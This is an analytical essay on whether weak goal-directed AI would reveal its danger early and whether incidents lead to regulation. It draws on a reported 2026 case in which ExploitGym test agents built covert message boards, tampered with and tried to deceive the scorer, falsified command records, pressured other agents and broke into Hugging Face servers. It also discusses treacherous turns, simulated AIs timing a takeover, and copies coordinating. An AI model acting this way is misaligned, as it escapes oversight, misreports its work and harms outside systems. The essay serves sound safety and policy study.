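Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become more important. Both remain central to how agents work, and METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning. The two men disagreed less than it might seem about whether written reasoning would be faithful, since Christiano also expected it to become less faithful on questions of a fixed difficulty, which a stronger model could answer without writing anything down.

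Habryka later pointed to strange passages in DeepSeek models' written reasoning as an early sign of what he had predicted. A critic replied that language models were still poor at combining even two or three facts internally, so they would have to keep reasoning in writing. Habryka answered that a model can get most difficult questions right when it has to answer immediately, and needs written reasoning only at the limit of its ability. If so, people could read how an agent approached a task it found hard, but might miss a harmful idea it could form without writing anything down.

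Companies mostly built a different kind of agent from the one Christiano preferred, so none of this shows that his kind would have been unsafe. But it weakens one reason for expecting early work on agents to be safe, because people who sped up that work could not choose how other companies would train their agents. Christiano has since become much more worried. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

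### The comparison nobody can make

To know whether strong predictors made agents more dangerous, we would have to compare today's agents with those people would have built without such predictors. Before language models, many of the best-known goal-directed programs played games and were useless for anything else. Perhaps developers would have slowly extended such programs to the wider world, producing clumsy agents that did visible but limited harm. This is the scenario that supporters of building agents early have in mind.

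But an agent needs to predict what its actions will do, so general agents may not have been possible until someone trained a good general predictor. If so, nobody could have built weak general agents first. The realistic alternative would have been to train each predictor as an agent as soon as it existed, instead of waiting for better predictors.

Self-driving cars are probably the nearest example of agents that developed largely without language models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether the time-horizon trend in software holds in other domains, including self-driving. METR found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels and often with less reliable data. Self-driving cars show that people can build useful agents without a strong language predictor, but they provide little evidence about general agents, because a car can't use its driving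 skill to raise money or copy itself to another computer.

A better substitute would be to take an older and a newer predictor and give both the same modern agent training. The figures below are invented:

| Predictor | Horizon in a simple scaffold | Horizon after modern agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Newer | 15 minutes | 8 hours |

The overhang for each predictor is the gap between its two horizons. The training multiplies the older predictor's horizon by 7.5 and the newer one's by 32, so waiting for the newer predictor makes the jump much larger. If the training multiplied both by 7.5, the jump would be the same for both, but the newer agent would reach just under two hours, almost four times the horizon of an agent made from the older predictor. A strong predictor can therefore make the first dangerous agent stronger even if the overhang doesn't grow.

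But if modern training also gave the older predictor an eight-hour horizon, the quality of the predictor would hardly matter, and slowing work on predictors would do little to keep early agents weak.

Researchers could run a small version of this experiment on models with public weights. It would be harder with the leading models, because companies have withdrawn some older ones and seldom release a new one before its agent training. The newer predictors were probably also trained on many records of agents at work, so they may already have some of the missing skills. Researchers would have to remove those records from the training data to find out how much a predictor can contribute to an agent without them.

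## Would a weak goal-directed system show that it is dangerous?

The argument for building weak goal-directed systems first depends on people seeing the danger while it is still small. In an online discussion from about 2020, one participant could not picture this happening, because the AIs that came to mind were either clever enough to hide bad aims until it was too late or too simple to have bad aims. The participant admitted that many human criminals fall between these extremes, but added that AI might pass through the human range of ability quickly.

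A clever dangerous system would carry out a treacherous turn. It would behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and act on its real aims once it is too strong for them to stop. Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts wants to divert money to buy itself computing power. If it steals a little in its first week, an auditor may catch it and the developers will retrain it. An agent that foresees this behaves exactly like an honest one, keeping perfect accounts until it also controls the audits.

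### Failures that gradual progress would expose

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah said that AI would probably improve gradually and would fail in ways short of extinction before it failed in ways that caused extinction. He could hardly imagine an AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if this happened before anyone had seen an AI deceive people in a less harmful case. He expected people to notice and investigate when an AI withheld something it should have mentioned, though he allowed that they might not be able to tell whether this was deliberate.

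Shah had explained the reasoning in a conversation the year before. If ability grows in small steps, the first system with some dangerous ability will be about the weakest system that could have it. It should therefore do only minor damage, and people can then switch it off, write a test for the problem and fix it. He thought work on one suspected problem was only 10 to 20% as valuable before anyone had a concrete example as it would be afterwards.

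The other person in that conversation doubted the tests because a capable system might be trying to pass them, so good results would prove little. Developers who keep changing a system until it passes could also end up with one that hides the problem, since it would pass just as well as a system without the problem.

Shah's favourite example shows how a simple system can still have a bad aim. A company trains a language model to take restaurant orders and earn money from customers. During training, the model can influence tips but not prices, so it learns to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. After deployment, customers discover that a sad story gets them a free meal. Many feel guilty and leave a large tip, so the model keeps giving away meals while the company loses millions of dollars. Engineers spend months finding the cause, and safety researchers then use the case as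 a warning about more capable systems.

The participant who had raised the dilemma replied that, by this standard, warnings had already happened. One was a well-known AI that went round in circles in a boat-racing game to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Shah thought that example had been surprisingly influential. In a later discussion, he was willing to count problems that developers catch in training as warnings, because these could persuade experts. The other participant had in mind deaths or losses of millions of dollars, because a warning was meant to persuade people who had ignored the evidence so far.

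The two disagreed partly about what to call a warning. Small failures in weak systems are very likely, and they can teach researchers a lot. But the restaurant model doesn't try to hide anything, so its developers could learn how a system picks up the wrong goal without learning whether a cleverer system with the wrong goal would wait before acting on it.

### Why somebody might attack too soon

An essay on warning shots argues that even AIs that wait will probably get the timing wrong. Suppose many AIs are secretly planning to seize power, and each has to judge when it will be strong enough. The most overconfident one will attack first, so its attack will probably fail and alert everybody. The essayist calls this the Leeroy Jenkins principle, after a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready.

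The essayist simulated 1,000 such AIs. Each needed ten years to prepare, and their estimates averaged ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and never close to ten. If an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the AIs make their estimates independently, the chance that none of them attacks too soon is:

chance of no early attack = (1/2)^*n*

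Here *n* is the number of AIs. With three AIs the chance is 12.5%, and with ten it is about 0.1%.

An AI could avoid this mistake by waiting until it was almost certain to win. But waiting is also risky, because people may replace the AI or a rival may strike first. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, by yrimon, adds that an AI unable to give its successors its own goals has reason to fear them. It might make a desperate attempt to stop the next model, for example by urging all its users to lobby politicians against the release. The essay describes such an attempt as a fire alarm that people should take very seriously. One reader doubted that it would happen, because an AI trained only to help with its current task may not care about its successors' goals.

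The Leeroy Jenkins argument is weaker if AI improves very quickly. In another of the essayist's simulations, developers released new AIs over 50 years, while the time needed to prepare a takeover fell from 100 years to one and the estimates became more accurate. The early AIs were still preparing when later ones, which needed little time and estimated this correctly, attacked successfully. The essayist considered this unlikely, but it looks more plausible now that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months.

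A participant in a related discussion separated three abilities: seizing power, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is strong enough to seize power. All three could improve gradually without producing a warning. If AIs can deceive people and judge their own strength before they can seize power, none will try to take over until it is likely to succeed. One reply asked why such an AI wouldn't deceive people about smaller things in the meantime. It might, if small deceptions served its aims and it thought it could get away with them. An AI that cared only about the long run would have much less reason to take the risk.

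A premature attack could still do harm. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* raises the possibility that a fairly weak system could cause a catastrophe by using dangers that already exist, for example by bribing people to start a nuclear war.

### Whether similar systems would wait together

In the essayist's simulations, each AI gambles independently, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model. If 1,000 copies all make the same estimate, there is in effect only one estimate, and the chance that no copy attacks too soon rises from almost zero to 50%. The copies might also agree to act at the same moment.

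One alignment researcher argued that this makes a warning about deception unlikely. If training produces a deceptive model and nobody notices, its copies can all wait for the best opportunity and then turn on people together, which would be much harder to recover from. A deceptive model would also have less reason to act in desperation before being replaced, because its replacement would probably share its goals.

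Shah disagreed, because he expected companies to adapt their models to different tasks and thought this later training would strongly affect each model's behavior. He saw no reason why badly aligned systems should all have the same wrong goal. The researcher gave three reasons why they might: exact copies have the same goals, further training tends to preserve existing goals, and a deceptive AI that helps to build its successor can pass its goals on. Shah also pointed out that a group of AIs can improve gradually, like a single AI, so a weak group should make mistakes before a strong group succeeds.

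### What agents did in tests

Real agents have fallen between the two kinds in the dilemma. METR (2025) used simple methods to monitor AI systems' written reasoning for reward hacking during its evaluations. It found that the systems knew their cheating went against what users intended, and cheated anyway. They were not careful enough, however, to keep the misconduct out of their reasoning.

These systems were goal-directed, because they chose actions to get a high score, and they were weak by the standards of 2026. Cheating on a test also does no lasting harm. But METR could see the misconduct because it could read their reasoning, and outsiders learned of it because METR published the result.

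According to The Decoder, METR went on to document dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic reported agents that had escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. But a weak system's misconduct can be obvious when it happens and still be rare enough to miss. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). At that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

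### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. An agent receives software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a very persistent research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but intended to keep each agent separate from the others and off the internet.

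Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of single agents at work, including the agents' reasoning. Most of these records were extremely long, so the investigators relied on other AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

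Roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to leave one another messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read a published description of the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they started several large projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer.

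Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

People had noticed parts of the problem long before anyone understood it. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives most of the dates:

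| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused, and closed the security gaps it had found |
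| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the intruders, two days after they first got into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

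### Whether this was the weak system people had in mind

The agents were goal-directed. When OpenAI's repairs on 5 July wiped out their first message board, agents built a new one within three days. Their goals also shifted. Some stopped working on their own tasks and did what they thought would help the group, even when this made them likely to fail. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents found others with little budget left and pressed them to sacrifice their runs for an experiment.

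These agents are harder to call weak. They found previously unknown security flaws and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably could not have reached the goals they reached together. But their judgement was poor. They spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, overloaded their communication system, and got in one another's way. They were strong enough to do harm but still careless about being seen, so a dangerous system may reveal itself well after it has stopped being weak.

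The harm was recoverable. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data, and copied some private test data to a place where anyone could read it. OpenAI said the incident had no effect on its customers' data. But by 19 July the agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which was much more access than they needed. The damage was limited partly because they were only pursuing a better score on a test. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more damage.

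The danger of a weak system can be visible only to the people running it. Outsiders saw the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, but the signs in May and June were all inside the company. The public might never have heard about those signs if the agents had not attacked another organisation. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail even after the attack.

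### How hard the agents tried to hide

The agents did take steps towards concealing their actions. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done. In about 7% of the records, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

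Nearly all of this was an attempt to fool the automatic scorer. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases his team found, an agent gave a misleading description of a malicious code change. The agents also did not try to disguise their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

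One of the investigators wrote that the agents could easily have been much harder to catch if they had concentrated on fooling human investigators. She felt that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and she was not sure that people would get another warning as clear. "Halfway" is a personal impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. Her point about concealment is better supported, because the agents had already developed some of the techniques and had only used them on a different target.

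The attack also provides some evidence for the argument that similar systems cooperate readily. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same research model. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack started, more than 90% soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

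However, copies of the same model did not all behave the same way. OpenAI quotes agents that saw what the group was doing and refused to join, and says that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated because it thought it should not harm real systems, but continued after a second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Cooperation made the group more powerful, but hundreds of agents that persuade, obstruct and misunderstand one another would have trouble keeping a plan secret for long. Fewer agents, or more disciplined ones, might manage it.

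### Whether badly written tasks explain it

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, objects that incidents like these are problems of badly specified tasks, not loss of control. Considerable evidence supports her objection. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had asked models with strong hacking skills to keep trying apparently impossible tasks and had removed many of the usual safeguards.

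The agents' behavior also fits this explanation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

But the instructions did tell each agent to use only the specified weakness, and they warned that any other approach would fail. The agents wrote at length about this rule and ways around it. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part, so an impossible task did not force an agent to attack anyone. People often give AI systems tasks that turn out to be impossible, and a safe system would stop and report the problem.

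Whether this counts as losing control depends on how strictly one defines it. For about eight weeks, agents did things that nobody had authorised, and the staff who saw parts of this did not realise how serious it was. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut the agents down. Supporters of building weak systems first would hope for roughly this pattern, in which control lapses but can be regained.

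The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but among many agents some would still misbehave, and one agent was enough to start the message board. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent in ten would break into other systems without the extra safeguards and one in 1,000 would do so with them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Among 20,000 agents, the safeguards would cut the number that break in from 2,000 to 20.

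Khlaaf's explanation also affects what people would learn. If the cause was a faulty test, the obvious lesson is to write better tests. But if training had taught the agents to pursue a score by whatever means worked, better tests would only remove one opportunity to do so. OpenAI's findings suggest both causes. It saw attempts to get round the limits of the test environment become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and says that training then reinforced this behaviour.

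### The systems that would wait

An AI that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave leaves no incident to investigate. We can therefore learn a lot about careless systems from the cases so far, but we can't use the number of cases to estimate how many systems are waiting. To find those, testers have to make a system believe that nobody is watching.

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First* proposes a game to study this. An agent earns points for collecting treasure and loses points if it breaks a rule within sight of a watchtower. The most valuable treasure is out of sight, and the agent can reach it only by breaking the rule. Researchers would have to train the agent to obey the rule everywhere, using only what they can see from the towers. If it still breaks the rule out of sight, it has learned to avoid getting caught. This test would be harder to run on a system that suspects a trap, and the agents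 in ExploitGym spent days thinking about how their test worked.

The earlier worked example used an 80% chance that people would see the danger from a weak goal-directed system and a 2% risk that the system would cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose instead that some systems show their danger openly and others hide it. If a system is open, people see the danger 95% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is still 2%. If it hides the danger, people see it only 20% of the time, and the risk is 10% because the system waits until it is stronger. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is 22.1% if the first dangerous system is open and 35.2% if it hides the danger.

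The total for building non-goal-directed systems first was 29.8%. With these invented figures, building goal-directed systems first is safer only if the chance that the first dangerous one would hide its danger is below about 59%.

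## Does visible danger lead to effective rules?

A warning is only useful if people respond to it well. The worked example, whose figures are invented, assumed a 50% chance that people would act effectively once they saw the danger. That chance cuts the total risk of building goal-directed systems first from 31.4% to 23.6%. A 20% chance would cut it only to 28.3%. Accidents in other industries, and the response to the AI incidents of 2026, give some idea of how high the chance is.

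### Why some accidents change the law

Political scientists call a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared what happened in US politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his definition, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about it at roughly the same time. Officials or companies that knew first could decide how to present the event, or keep it quiet.

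The idea goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued in 1984 that laws depend on three things that develop mostly separately. People have to see a problem, specialists have to have a solution ready, and the political mood has to be favourable. When all three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly. An accident can make people see the problem, but it doesn't provide a solution or the votes to pass it.

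Birkland's cases show how much the visibility of harm matters. Congress had failed for 14 years to agree on an oil spill cleanup law, but it passed one the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez covered part of the Alaskan coast in oil in March 1989. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people were already bitterly divided about nuclear power.

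*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events, such as major accidents, change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that groups often try to widen or contain an issue afterwards. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a theory of why policy can stay the same for decades even when an issue gets a lot of attention. In this theory, a settled arrangement called a policy monopoly controls how people define the issue and who takes part in decisions, and policy changes suddenly if the monopoly breaks down.

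### Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Three well-known accidents did lead to rules:

| Accident | Rule that followed | Time taken | What people had already drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects | US drug law, 10 October 1962 | 87 days after the story reached the American public | A Senate bill from 1961 |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | US rule on emergency planning, August 1980 | About 17 months | A government task force's proposal from December 1978 |
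| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | International convention on notification, 26 September 1986 | Five months | Voluntary international guidelines from January 1985 |

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. It harmed very few in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, mainly over high prices, but other senators had removed much of his drug regulation bill. After the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress quickly passed a stronger version.

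The new law made companies prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Other parts of the law were more relevant, such as the end of automatic approval when the FDA missed a deadline. But Congress largely passed a bill that Kefauver had already written to address a different problem.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. The regulator already had the power to make rules, so it could require emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant without waiting for Congress to pass a general reform. The nuclear companies also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

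After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to tell its neighbours promptly about an accident that could affect them, but it does not cover how to build or run a reactor. Governments took until 1994 to agree on a convention about that, so they got the easier rule eight years before the one that might prevent another accident.

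In all three cases somebody had already drafted a rule, and nobody seriously disputed which product or plant had caused the trouble. Governments also had an agency or international body that could carry out the rule. We can't use these cases to estimate how often accidents lead to rules, because they are famous partly for the rules that followed. But they do suggest what to look for in 2026, and how long to wait before calling the response a failure.

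### What the AI companies did in 2026

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety. The main pause lasted two weeks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

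Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

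The Wall Street Journal also reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But users had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

These were real sacrifices for a company in a race, and no law required OpenAI to make them, but they were brief. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 7% in 11 days, so a pause of that length gives researchers very little extra time. It is more useful for making repairs, and OpenAI used its pause to make them.

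It's harder to say how well the repairs worked. The September incident happened two months after OpenAI understood the first one, which suggests that the early repairs left important gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem was much wider than one break-in.

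### Voluntary measures by governments

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

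On 16 October, three US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity published a more detailed measure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Each agent should have access only to what its task requires and communicate with other agents only through intended channels. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and be able to stop them quickly. If something goes wrong, companies should tell the people affected and the government.

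The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits on their task. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. In May and June, OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board and didn't realise how serious it was. The guidance would have given them agreed criteria for judging what they saw and a plan for what to do next.

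Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments used for AI tests. It is only guidance, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that it creates no legal duty to report anything. The article argues for a standard report on near misses that companies and countries could share. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves the victims of these incidents dangerously exposed.

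The incidents probably did not start this work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI plan and a workshop in May 2026. The incidents may have led the agencies to work faster or pay more attention to tests, but the agencies already had a reason to write something.

Britain's AI Security Institute changed its methods after agents took unauthorised actions in its tests. By 1 October it had described extra layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs. This is a fairly clear case of people learning from recoverable accidents, although the institute was correcting its own tests and did not need to persuade a company or a legislature.

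### Letters, subpoenas and investigations

On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman asking for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data about the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later subpoenaed OpenAI. ITWeb reports that he also joined more than 20 other attorneys general in calling on Congress to urgently regulate large AI models.

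Investigations matter more after an AI incident than after an oil spill, because AI companies hold so much of the evidence. *After Disaster* describes events that the public and officials discover together, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns about companies controlling the evidence, citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. It does not claim that AI companies have the same motives. But without subpoenas or reporting duties, the public depends on what a company chooses to publish.

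### Binding law

A few states already had laws on frontier AI when the attack happened. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed another on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and it requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. These laws shouldn't be counted as responses to the attack, though the attack may make them easier to enforce.

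Congress has produced many proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the main ones, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that two representatives introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The last column of this table covers whether each bill would have applied to the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

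| Bill | What it would do | Would it have applied in July? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | Probably not, because it leaves out incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The reporting duty might have; the emergency power probably not |
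| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking | Probably |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | Yes, if it covered OpenAI's models, because it would have paused their development |

As with the 1962 drug law, an alarming event gave the Kill Switch Act's sponsors an opportunity, but the bill's main power would not have covered that event. The sponsors had presumably been working on the bill already, since two days is very little time to write one. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors released in June. The earliest proposals after the attack were mostly ones people had already prepared, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

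The Senate moved more slowly than its members had hoped. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. By late November, no federal proposal had become law (Tam, *United States*).

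One obstacle is President Trump, who has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation" and said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone takes part. The Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

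Agreement between the parties on AI rules may be possible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI safety caucus with members from both parties, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". But the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act disagree about state laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants to let states keep stricter rules, and her Republican co-author had not accepted her changes by the end of November.

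By 1 December, four and a half months after Hugging Face's announcement, Congress had not passed a law. That is longer than it took to pass the 1962 drug law once the story was public, a little less than the Chernobyl convention took, and far less than the 17 months after Three Mile Island. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Congress won't act. But AI agents are improving much faster than nuclear reactors were, so a delay that was tolerable in 1979 might be too long now.

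### What the public thought

Americans are worried about AI, but it's hard to tell how much of the worry came from the incidents. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about the same size, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but other things had changed too, including public warnings from AI researchers and the companies' calls to slow down.

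In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Other polls also found strong support for caution. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the US had to develop it faster than China.

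In both the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, people were also more worried that somebody would use AI to hurt others than that AI would do so by itself. This counts against the case for building weak goal-directed systems first, because a person who hears about a break-in by AI agents may conclude that the world needs better protection against hackers, which is true but leaves out most of the danger.

None of these polls isolates the effect of the attack on Hugging Face. A better test would be to give half of a random sample an accurate account of the attack and the other half something unrelated, then ask both groups which rules they support. Asking again a few months later would show whether any effect lasted.

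In one November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two different issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which people dislike because they are noisy and use electricity and water. A new Congress could satisfy many of these voters without passing any rule about agents.

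### The case against expecting a good response

Nate Soares doubted the value of warnings long before these incidents. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and Soares thought it should have persuaded governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal. A ban looked fairly easy because few researchers do this work, much of it depends on public money, and he thought the research had little benefit. Yet people who tried to change policy had achieved almost nothing. Soares concluded that governments would do even worse with AI, where companies have enormous sums at stake and the danger is more abstract.

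He considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only small or imprecise government interventions, which he found hard to believe. The second was that the people giving good advice may have been too junior, and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but wanted a reason to think that these advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

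A commenter objected that COVID was only one example. Governments had taken strong action after the September 11 attacks. They had also acted before any disaster to address the Y2K computer bug, secure Soviet nuclear weapons and track asteroids. The commenter thought success depended on factors such as whether decision-makers felt personally at risk and had responses ready. Another participant replied that AI was a much harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had.

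COVID might also be a poor guide because focusing-event theory concerns sudden events that harm a particular group, and the pandemic spread over months and affected nearly everybody. More importantly, scientists still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory. Drug companies could not plausibly deny what thalidomide had done, whereas virologists could reasonably say that nobody had proved their research caused the pandemic. OpenAI's responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face is much clearer, because OpenAI admitted it.

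Yudkowsky and Soares discussed COVID again in 2025, on the If Anyone Builds It page about warning shots. They wrote that gain-of-function research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, and that it might have become a more political issue, making a ban harder. But a note on the page says the US government seemed inclined to stop funding this research. If so, the warning had some effect after about five years, which would be far too slow for AI.

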